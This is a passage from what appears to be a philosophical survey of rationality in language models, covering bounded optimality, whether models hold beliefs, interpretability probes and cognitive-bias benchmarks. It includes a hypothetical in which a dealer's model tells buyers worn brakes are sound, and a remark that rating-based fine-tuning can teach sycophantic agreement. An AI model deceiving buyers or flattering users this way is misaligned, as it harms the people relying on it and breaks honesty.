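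Bounded optimality is therefore a single standard whose requirements differ between agents. It also avoids the objection in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* that the norm for machines is a description of human reasoning, since M can stand for a brain or a chip. But its scope is limited. Russell and Subramanian start from what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all", and the designer supplies the utilities, so an agent can be bounded-optimal even if its goal is pointless.

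### Where machine limits differ in kind

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to three limits: people have one lifetime to learn in, one brain to think with, and no way to copy what they know into another brain. Machines can be built without these limits. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens of text, which would take a person more than 5,000 years to say aloud without a break. Developers can also copy what one system has learned directly into another.

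These differences affect what good reasoning looks like. Computers can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first. Griffiths argues that such subgoals result from limited computation and are not a necessary part of intelligence. If so, a criterion that required rational agents to break problems into intelligible parts would be biased toward humans. But most problems are much larger than the cube, and language models working on long tasks often write themselves lists of steps, much as people do.

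Language models also have limits. A model can take in only a fixed amount of text at once, called its context window. In many current models this is hundreds of thousands of tokens, while psychologists put human short-term memory at between four and nine items. *Less is More* (2025) attributes the narrowness of human working memory to the brain's tight energy budget. But a person who reads a long contract remembers some of it a week later, whereas a model without added memory does not. Boddington (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the limits of human cognition, and the poverty of 'rationality'*, doubts that "limitation" is the right word for such differences, since nobody calls a flute limited for not being a keyboard instrument. That is a fair warning against ranking minds in general, but a difference is a limitation when it prevents a person or machine from doing a task they have taken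 on.

Lack of memory can make the classical axioms more suitable for a machine than for a person. Thornley's policy protects people with gaps in their preferences from money pumps, but a model that forgets each session cannot follow it. A model that ranks its options completely and transitively, and keeps to that ranking, needs no memory to avoid them.

### Asking the agent

Another way to fit the standard to the agent is to let the agent decide. According to Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, a way of behaving is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing it analysed, provided the analysis gives her no new facts. A gambler who regrets a bet because the horse lost may have been rational, but someone who regrets her choices because a theorist has shown her that they form a cycle was not.

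The definition has an odd consequence, which Gilboa accepts. Suppose two people make the usual choices in Allais's problem, and a theorist explains the independence axiom to them. If one understands it and wants to change her answer, she was irrational, while the other, who doesn't understand it and changes nothing, was rational. Gilboa defends the definition as a guide to which axioms are worth teaching. If people want to change their choices once they understand an axiom, teaching it helps them by their own standards. If they understand it and still don't want to change their choices, the theory needs to change.

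Gilboa thought the definition hard to apply to computer programs, because it requires talking to the decision maker and measuring her regret or discomfort. No program could discuss the independence axiom in 2010, but language models can, and one may well reply that it would now choose differently. That reply is weak evidence of anything like a wish, since fine-tuning on people's ratings can teach a model to agree with whatever users say.

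Gilboa mentions in a footnote that researchers can sometimes infer regret from behaviour by posing the same decision again after the analysis. They could do this more cleanly with a language model than with a person, because they could give one copy of the model a sound analysis of its choices and another copy an equally long and confident analysis that contains a fallacy. If the model changed its choices in both cases, it would merely be going along with whatever it was told. If it changed them only after the sound analysis, and then chose consistently among new gambles with different sums, it would have something that functions like a wish to change, whether or not it felt any discomfort.

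Such a change might last only until the end of the conversation. It could still count, since a person with amnesia can sincerely want to change and forget by morning. But if the change has to last, a developer must usually store the lesson or retrain the model, and we may then be measuring the developer's wish. A pocket calculator also passes the test, as easily as the person who stared blankly, because it keeps its answers whatever anyone explains to it. It makes more sense to apply the test only to agents that can follow the analysis, and to call the calculator arational.

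### Whether this excuses every failure

An agent can still fall short of a standard fitted to its limits. Lieder and Griffiths argue that these must be the agent's actual limits, measured independently of the behaviour researchers want to explain. Otherwise every failure might seem excusable, since a clerk who loses a file has a forgetful brain, and a program that gives a bad answer was running the only code it had. In one kind of experiment, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn points for correct answers. Waiting improves each judgement but leaves time for fewer of them. People wait longer than the best possible trade-off requires, although psychologists have more often accused them of deciding too fast.

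The reply depends heavily on that independent measurement, because the method Lieder and Griffiths recommend lets researchers revise the limits they assumed when a prediction fails, and with enough revisions almost any behaviour could come out as optimal. They also waver about whether they are offering a standard. They call bounded optimality "a realistic normative standard" for human thinking, but also describe their approach as a methodological device and not a new norm for assessing people's judgements.

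In this respect machines are easier to judge than people. Engineers can look up how much memory a computer has and count the steps it takes. They can rarely prove that a program is the best one for its machine, but they can prove that it is not by writing a better one for the same machine.

With a language model, it is harder to settle what counts as the same machine. If the weights are part of the machine, only the instructions and the surrounding software can be improved, and most of the model's errors are excused. If the weights are part of the program, any better set of weights that runs on the same chips shows that the model fell short. The right choice depends on what the person making the judgement could have changed. A company that rents a finished model can fairly ask whether better instructions would have produced better answers, while the model's developer also has to ask whether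 better training would have.

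## Belief: whether a machine has states that can be rational or irrational

An economist can test a model's choices for consistency, and an engineer can compare two programs by their results, without deciding whether the machine believes anything. Norms for belief can't be applied this way, because a program that prints a contradiction violates them only if it believes what it prints.

The quickest argument that language models have beliefs is that most can name the capital of France, so they seem to know it, and whatever someone knows they also believe. Hofweber and colleagues consider this too simple. People can learn a word's meaning from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow that a deer has passed, but the dictionary and the snow only carry information without knowing anything. The same might be true of a language model.

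### States that aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that states inside a language model represent the world, but not every representation is a belief. Someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant, and so represent something false, without doing anything wrong. If they believed it, the belief would be defective even if it gave them confidence in the kitchen, because on this view truth is the standard of correctness for belief.

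Pre-training sets a different standard, under which a state inside the model is correct if it improves the model's predictions of text. If most text about goldfish repeats the myth that they forget everything within seconds, a state that represents goldfish as forgetful will improve the predictions and so count as correct. Hofweber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that builds a detailed internal picture of the world. The picture may well be true, but a simpler, false one would be just as correct by this standard if it predicted the text equally well.

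They conclude that a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs. They also conclude that coherence norms don't apply to it, because its training text is full of contradictions that an accurate model of the text would reproduce. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

A developer can make truth, as well as prediction, a standard for a model's states. Raters can reward truthful answers during fine-tuning. A camera can make the states respond to what is in front of it, much as eyesight does for people. The developer can also choose training text because it is true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

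Hofweber and colleagues claim only that such models might well have beliefs. They note that human raters reward answers the raters believe to be true, and that a camera records only how things look. But people also learn from fallible teachers and eyes, so these doubts count equally against human belief. Some training avoids raters' opinions, for instance by rewarding a model when a program confirms its answer to a mathematical problem.

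The claim about pre-trained models is less secure. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet people track the truth in many matters. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point against sceptics who say that a model only predicts words, but it also counts against the truth-norm argument. If the process that shaped a state also set its standard of correctness, a false belief that helped someone have more children would not be defective.

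One could answer that natural selection gave parts of the body narrower jobs. A heart's job is to pump blood, although selection favoured hearts only because pumping helped animals to reproduce. But pre-training might similarly give part of a model the narrower job of recording what is true, because that helps to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why this can happen in a brain but not in a model. People learn from the world, while models learn from text about it. That difference matters, but a historian who knows the Battle of Hastings only from chronicles still has beliefs about the battle. The dispute affects few systems in public use, since developers fine-tune nearly all of them.

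### How strongly a model believes something

Even if a fine-tuned model has beliefs, its token probabilities don't directly show how strong they are. After the words "New Orleans is in", a model might give "Louisiana" a probability of 0.6 because the sentence could also continue with "the" or "trouble", not because it is 60% confident about where the city is.

Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim, and looking at the probabilities of its possible replies. "Yeah" and "indeed" express agreement as well as "yes" does, so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to get as(p). They do the same for the ways of dissenting to get ds(p). A model may also dodge the question, so they define its credence as assent's share of the replies that do answer:

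cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose p is the claim that a museum opens on Mondays. When asked whether p is true, the model assents with probability 0.54, dissents with probability 0.06 and otherwise gives an evasive answer. Its credence in p is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. When asked whether the museum does not open on Mondays, the model assents with probability 0.20 and dissents with probability 0.60, so its credence in not-p is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The two credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.15 instead of 1.

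This is a defect in anything that aims at truth. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. One measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. If the museum opens on Mondays, the model's score is 0.1² + 0.25² = 0.0725, while credences of 0.825 and 0.175 would score 0.06125. If the museum stays shut, the model scores 1.3725 and the coherent pair 1.36125. The proof applies to any believer, human or not, that has accuracy as a goal, which is why Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models fine-tuned for truthfulness and not to those that are only pre-trained.

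A sum of 1.15 might instead come from a bias towards answering yes, just as the models in Buchanan and Foster's investment tests were biased towards whichever option came first. A researcher could check by asking about something the model has no evidence about, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and then whether it is odd. If the model had a credence of 0.575 in each, the excess would probably come from that bias and have nothing to do with museums.

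Real incoherence in fine-tuned models is also hard to interpret. Pre-training taught them to match contradictory text, and fine-tuning taught them to be truthful, so two inconsistent answers could be a failure of rationality or a success at matching text. To tell these apart, Peter Hase and co-authors trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the view that rational norms have some effect on models. But a program that only copied the statistics of its text would also be as incoherent as the text, so the result seems to fit the view that rational norms have no effect just as well.

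The formula also fails for any model that can lie, as Hofweber and colleagues admit, because it measures only the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers. If a car dealer instructs a model to sell a used car, and the model tells every buyer that the brakes are sound, the formula assigns the model a high credence that the brakes are sound, even if the model has processed a mechanic's report that they are worn. To say that the model is lying, we need an account of belief that doesn't equate what the model believes with what it says. Hofweber and colleagues doubt whether anyone can give such an account for language models.

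### Whether belief requires language

The philosopher Donald Davidson tied belief even more closely to speech. His main argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, is that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language.

Davidson defended the first step by appealing to surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket will be surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thought this surprise involves realising that one's earlier belief was false, which requires a concept of belief. For the second step, he suggested that we can understand that a belief is false only if we have the idea of a world that exists independently of what anyone thinks. In his view, a creature gets that idea only by comparing its beliefs with others' beliefs about the same things, a process he called triangulation. He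 held that this process requires language.

The first step is doubtful. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Peter Carruthers explains surprise without any thoughts about belief. A mechanism might detect a conflict between "there is a coin" and "there is no coin", and respond by widening the eyes and raising alertness. Robert Lurz objects to the second step because people routinely attribute beliefs to creatures that can't speak. Even if those attributions are unjustified, people can make them, so a creature without language might make them too, and might then be able to triangulate.

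Roskies adds in *Davidson on Believers* that Davidson would surely credit a silent person with beliefs, so Davidson needs an independent reason to rank speech above other behaviour. For Roskies, assuming that rationality presupposes language is a linguistic bias. Davidson is usually interpreted as following Descartes in treating creatures without language as mindless machines, but Couto proposes a more charitable interpretation.

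Davidson's account is human-centred because it makes a capacity that only humans were known to have a condition for any thought. Yet chatbots come closer to meeting that condition than apes do, since they can discuss a user's beliefs and explain why one is false. It is less clear whether they triangulate, because a model that handles only text shares few objects with the people it talks to. A model with a camera that tells an engineer "you think the valve is shut, but it is open" comes closer. If it does so reliably, Davidson's argument gives little reason to deny that it has beliefs, though a critic could still doubt that it has the concept of belief rather than just using the word.

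### Belief as whatever makes behaviour predictable

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes several ways to predict what a thing will do. We can apply physics, or we can assume that the thing works as its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also use the intentional strategy, which is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. With this strategy, we can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way as a believer in the full sense, even if it cannot speak and has no concept of belief.

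Dennett does not credit a thing with beliefs just because its behaviour fits them. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excludes it because we already knew that it would stay put, so crediting it with beliefs doesn't help us to predict anything.

Dennett argues that a thermostat can have beliefs even if engineers can predict its behavior without mentioning them. Otherwise, humans would be disqualified too as soon as Martian physicists could predict every movement of our particles. The Martians would still miss real patterns that we can describe only in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and tones of voice, and the effect on the market is the same.

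According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics still object that, on Dennett's view, thermostats and laptops count as believers. Dennett accepts that a thermostat has beliefs, but perhaps only half a dozen, and they are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. As we add eyes, ears and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, the thermostat's states suit fewer other uses, and it becomes more natural to say that they are about the temperature of a room.

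Dennett's account is the least human-centred of these. He rejects "parochial grounds" for separating artefacts from true believers. Applying his strategy to a language model still takes some care. With people, Dennett begins by assuming desires for things like food, comfort and entertainment. Nobody has an equivalent list for a model, beyond the task a developer or user has given it.

Under the intentional strategy, we first assume that a system is perfectly rational, then revise that assumption downward where necessary. Dennett says that when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. On this view, a machine can be irrational about some things if it is mostly rational about others. If it contradicted itself on every subject, we couldn't predict anything by treating it as rational, and it would be arational rather than irrational.

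Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. The more capable a model is, the better they can generally predict its outputs from a belief they infer it to have. On Dennett's view, this is evidence that the more capable models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues could accept the finding but reject that conclusion, because a state can be useful for prediction without having truth as its standard.

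Dennett's account also handles lying better than the credence formula does. Suppose the car dealer's model praises the brakes to buyers but orders new brake pads when the dealer asks it to plan repairs. We predict its behaviour best by supposing that it believes the brakes are worn and aims to sell the car. If it only talked to buyers, though, we would have much less evidence of what it believes.

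### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein think that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a model's beliefs. Economists can measure how strongly people believe something by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, models also did little besides produce text. Models now carry out long tasks with software tools, so researchers can learn more from their behaviour. Researchers can also read and change every number inside a model, an advantage they don't have when studying people.

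Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, something that marks a statement as true or false and that the model uses when it produces text. Researchers usually search for this with a probe, a small separate program. The probe receives some of the numbers the model computes while processing a statement, but not the statement itself, and predicts whether the model treats the statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what a probe finds belief-like, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

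- Accuracy: the states are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the states are roughly consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rewords a statement, and extend to compound statements.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the states works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the states, in the way one would expect of beliefs, to produce its output.

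Accuracy alone is not enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained highly accurate probes, but their test statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently found a property that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either, since a probe might pick up what most Westerners believe, which is also fairly coherent.

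Researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing the state and seeing how the output changes. Suppose a model is asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the model's internal state so that it represents the claim that umbrellas keep people dry as false instead of true. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

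Most of these conditions could apply to any believer, but uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth the same way across subjects, mainly helps researchers who study models. Nobody requires human brains to store beliefs about cities and numbers in the same way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, and allow that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. A model that fails this condition may therefore still have beliefs, but ones that are hard for us to read.

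Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes thought logging, which means building a system that records another system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would be much less informative, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a full statement, such as "a war has broken out", could be something the system believes or something it is trying to bring about.

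Existing methods can do part of this. Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to detect from its internal numbers whether a black piece was on a particular square. When researchers changed those numbers to indicate a white piece there, the network's moves better suited a board with a white piece on that square. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, because the numbers affect its play as well as correlating with the position of the pieces.

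The evidence is patchier for language models. Researchers edited one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not complete them with the Eiffel Tower's name. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably make both connections.

Another method, the sparse auto-encoder, represents a model's activity as a short list of features drawn from a very large set. Researchers at Anthropic used one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Claude talk about the bridge constantly. This feature looks like a concept rather than a belief, because it stands for an object and not a claim. Chalmers concluded in early 2025 that no broad and reliable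 technique for thought logging existed.

### What the sceptics can still say

Some sceptics object that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things words stand for. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this objection, known as the symbol grounding problem, does not rule out beliefs in language models. Chalmers suggests that models may inherit the meanings of their words from the people who already use them. He adds that models can at least represent the structure of the world, and the Othello network is a small example.

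*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies to attempts to debunk the idea that language models have minds. It argues that our ordinary habit of crediting them with beliefs and desires gives us some reason to think they have them, though further evidence could overturn it. It recommends more caution about crediting them with consciousness. But the habit is weak evidence, given how readily people see agents where there are none.

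Sceptics also point out that models are unreliable. Chalmers replies that people get many things wrong too, and that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer may simply have a false belief. He suggests that a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question may be making different judgements at different times. A sceptic can fairly say that a person whose answers changed like that would have no settled belief on the subject. But this objection applies only to subjects on which the model's answers change, and the model may still have beliefs where its answers are consistent, such as on the capital of France.

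Chalmers also considers whether belief might depend on details of human psychology that scientists haven't yet discovered. He calls such a notion "chauvinistic" because it could exclude Martians as well as machines. He doubts that our ordinary word "belief" is so narrow. If it is, he proposes replacing it with broader notions that don't require a mind, such as a system's goals and its models of the world. Even a thermostat has both, since it represents the current temperature and works toward a target.

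This avoids the dispute about minds, but it doesn't show that norms of rationality apply. A thermostat that registers 60 degrees in a room at 70 is faulty, not irrational. Its reading is defective because it is false, so a state can be held to a standard of truth without being open to rational criticism. The thermostat can't use one representation in forming another, or give one up because it conflicts with the rest.

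Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms for revising beliefs don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model, and because retraining or editing changes a model from outside. But models also take in new information from prompts during a conversation, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, and a prompt can contain evidence. Suppose a doctor gives a model a patient's notes, which record an allergy to penicillin, and the model recommends amoxicillin. When asked, it correctly says that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. If the doctor then points out the conflict and the model withdraws its recommendation for that reason, it makes sense to call the original combination irrational. But if the model would have withdrawn any recommendation the doctor questioned, the withdrawal is no evidence that it was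 responding to the conflict.

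## Tests written for people and given to machines

A doctor who wants to know whether a model notices conflicts in its beliefs, or merely gives way when questioned, has to test it. Psychologists have designed many tests of reasoning, but for people. A test directly measures performance, which is how well behaviour on a task meets some standard of success. Researchers usually want to know about competence, the underlying ability to meet that standard. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student copies from a neighbour, or understate it, as when a student who knows the subject panics in the exam.

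The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965, and people usually explain competence as a kind of knowledge. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026), Millière and Rathkopf define it instead as the computational capacity to meet the standard under ideal conditions, so the distinction can apply to machines even if they know nothing. They complain that researchers apply the distinction to people in both directions, but to language models almost always in one. Critics ask whether a model that succeeds really has the ability, but when a model fails, few ask whether something other than a lack of ability caused the failure.

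### Side demands that hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf call this neglect auxiliary oversight. It is the mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test of that ability, when an unrelated demand of the test may have caused the failure. One of their examples comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who studied how to test a model's grasp of grammar. A researcher can show a model two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better English. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences.

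A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" start with the same two words, so only the remaining words can make a difference to their probabilities. Suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" 0.002, and that it gives "studied" 0.01 after either. The rest of the grammatical sentence then has a probability of 0.0004 and the rest of the ungrammatical one 0.00002, which makes the grammatical sentence 20 times more likely. But if a researcher numbers the sentences and asks the same model which is grammatical, it may answer 2 simply because that option came last, and so get the question wrong even though its probabilities clearly separate the sentences.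 Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities gave different results from asking, and often better ones.

Millière and Rathkopf conclude that answering questions about grammar is a different ability from tracking grammar. This is plausible, since a three-year-old can use many verbs correctly without being able to discuss them. But comparing probabilities has a weakness too, because a model might assign "child has" a higher probability only because the phrase is more common. Researchers can guard against this with sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is lost", in which the noun nearest the verb is plural but the correct verb is singular. The right method also depends on the purpose of the test. A publisher who wants a model to answer authors' questions about grammar should test it by asking such questions.

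Unequal instructions can also hide an ability. In "The dog that the cats chase barks", the verb "barks" has to agree with "dog", not the nearer "cats". Lakretz and co-authors reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no explanation of the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts in 2023, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A few examples could hardly have taught the models English grammar, so the examples probably just made the task clear.

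A model may also do better if it can write out intermediate steps instead of answering at once, just as people may get a sum right on paper that they get wrong in their heads. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers, without writing anything. In one test, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to complete the sentence by naming what was too big. After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Competing processes inside a model can also cause failures. Neel Nanda and co-authors trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network developed a general method, but for a while the answers it had already memorised interfered with it.

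The risk is that researchers could explain away any failure this way. Webb and co-authors reported that models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles, such as working out that MNO becomes MNQ if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then used a shuffled alphabet, and the models' scores fell. They took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and co-authors replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without running a program. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply credible. They would treat counting as a side demand if the failure came from parts of the model that play no role in its successes, but that is difficult to establish without looking inside the model. A simpler check is to give the model the position of every letter and see whether it still fails, which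 would show that counting was not the only problem.

### Species-fair comparisons

Psychologists faced this problem with infants long before anyone tested a language model. Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. Yet they drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, perhaps because they can't control their hands well. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends testing machines with the same care, and calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for the practical limits of each side.

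One method is to give machines human limits. Researchers can fool an image-recognition network into calling a cat a dog by making changes to the photograph that are too small for people to see. This apparently deep difference between human and machine vision could be partly due to human eyes blurring such details. Elsayed and co-authors put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. The altered cat pictures had visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also called them dogs.

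Researchers can also test people under the constraints that machines face. Some networks confidently labelled a pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle, a mistake that seems less absurd given that they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone found that people choosing from a few labels on the same list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Sometimes a fair test needs different materials for people and machines. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the piece is below a certain size. On the same pieces, the accuracy of neural networks declined gradually, and Ullman and co-authors concluded that networks recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But they had chosen the pieces through experiments on people. When Funke and co-authors selected pieces that suited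 the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

Fair conditions do not always remove the difference between people and machines, so insisting on them isn't just a way of excusing machines. Kim and co-authors trained nine networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone argues that neither poor eyesight nor a restricted list of answers can explain this, so it probably reflected a real lack of ability in those networks.

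The human side of a comparison needs checking as well. The philosopher Cameron Buckner invented the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI researchers have examined machines' performance sceptically but paid very little attention to how they choose and score the human equivalent. If a critic faults a model for choosing inconsistently between gambles, for instance, the fair comparison is with people given the same gambles, many of whom would make the choices that Allais described.

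### Succeeding in an unhuman way

The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem by a different process from the human one, however well it does. Suppose a model adds numbers by a general method that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf hold that it can add, because the method works for new sums. A model that had only memorised a list of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the list.

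On this view, the list falls short because it has gaps, not because people do sums differently. A table that covers every position of a Rubik's cube has no gaps, so the chauvinist would need another reason to deny that a program using it can solve the cube.

An unfamiliar method can still be a reason for caution, because it may fail in unexpected places. Many image networks relied on texture more than shape, so they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Someone who knew how these networks worked could have predicted that mistake, which their scores on ordinary photographs did not reveal. Noticing the difference was not chauvinism, though concluding from it alone that the networks could not recognise cats would have been. Firestone reports that networks learned to rely on shape when researchers trained them on images in which texture did not help identify the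 object.

Some people would reply that human thought is the only proper standard, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for deciding what to look for. They object only to making resemblance to humans a condition of competence, because that would settle by definition a question that should be tested by experiment.

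### What tests of human biases found

Since the 1970s psychologists have collected problems that people predictably get wrong. In one, 995 nurses and 5 doctors take part in a study, and a randomly chosen participant named John lives in a fancy neighbourhood, speaks well and invests a lot of time in his career. Many people guess that John is a doctor. But nurses outnumber doctors by 199 to 1, so John is probably a nurse unless the description is more than 199 times as likely to fit a doctor as a nurse.

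*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models, now several generations old, on twelve problems of this general kind, ten times each. GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning 69.2% of the time. The smallest model, Llama 2 7b, was wrong 77.5% of the time. Most of the errors were not ones people make. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error most often, but only in 21.7% of its answers. Google's Bard once worked out correctly that two cards had to be turned over, but then answered with only one.

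Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted an answer as "human-like" if it was either the typical human error or correct and soundly reasoned. By this measure GPT-4 was the most human-like model, at 73.3%, almost entirely because it was usually right. This criterion is generous to people, since psychologists chose these problems because people often get them wrong. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also treat a model's inconsistency between runs as a further kind of irrationality. That may be so, but people normally answer each problem only once, so there is no human figure to compare it with.

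Later researchers tested more models on more biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and gave them to 20 models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that 45 models gave answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models showed up to 39.5% less bias. More specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%, so some of the apparent irrationality came from how researchers worded the questions.

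*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined such problems with games and personality questionnaires, and compared 20 models with published human results. The larger models generally scored higher and showed fewer biases than people in most of the decision-making tests. In strategic games, however, only one model beat the human score of 0.72.

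Some of these scores mean much less than others. One questionnaire has the model rate its agreement with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings", and strong agreement counts as a sign of rationality. A person who agrees is reporting a habit, but a model may agree because people who fill in such questionnaires often do, whether or not it has any feelings to examine. In several of the games, Zhou and colleagues scored players as more rational the more often they betrayed a partner or kept money back from a common fund. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the games were too complex for most models, but a model could also score badly by being generous, and the study found that models tended to cooperate more than people.

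*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where breaking a moral rule would produce a better result, the models were more inclined than people to do nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

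Whether omission bias is an error is debatable. It is one if only results matter, but if killing is worse than letting die, the models were often right. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue on similar grounds that removing a bias is never neutral, since developers must decide what to put in its place. If a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve into one, neither staying on course nor swerving is neutral. They also point out that mental shortcuts often serve people well. Sacco (2025), in *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*, adds that many habits that look irrational in a laboratory may have suited life in small foraging groups, and questions whether abstract rationality is the right benchmark for people or for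 machines.

These are good reasons not to treat every departure from a textbook answer as a defect. But the origin of a habit does not change the probability that John is a nurse. If a hospital uses a model to estimate a patient's chance of having a rare disease, a wrong estimate will mislead the doctor even if our ancestors would have made the same mistake.

### Errors that people do not make

A test designed to detect human biases can miss a bias peculiar to machines. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, regardless of what "no" meant, while people did not. Suppose a woman asks a model whether she should keep her father on life support, and it says no. If she had asked whether she should take him off life support, it might also have said no. Either answer could pass for considered advice,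 and a researcher who asked the question in only one form would not discover the bias.

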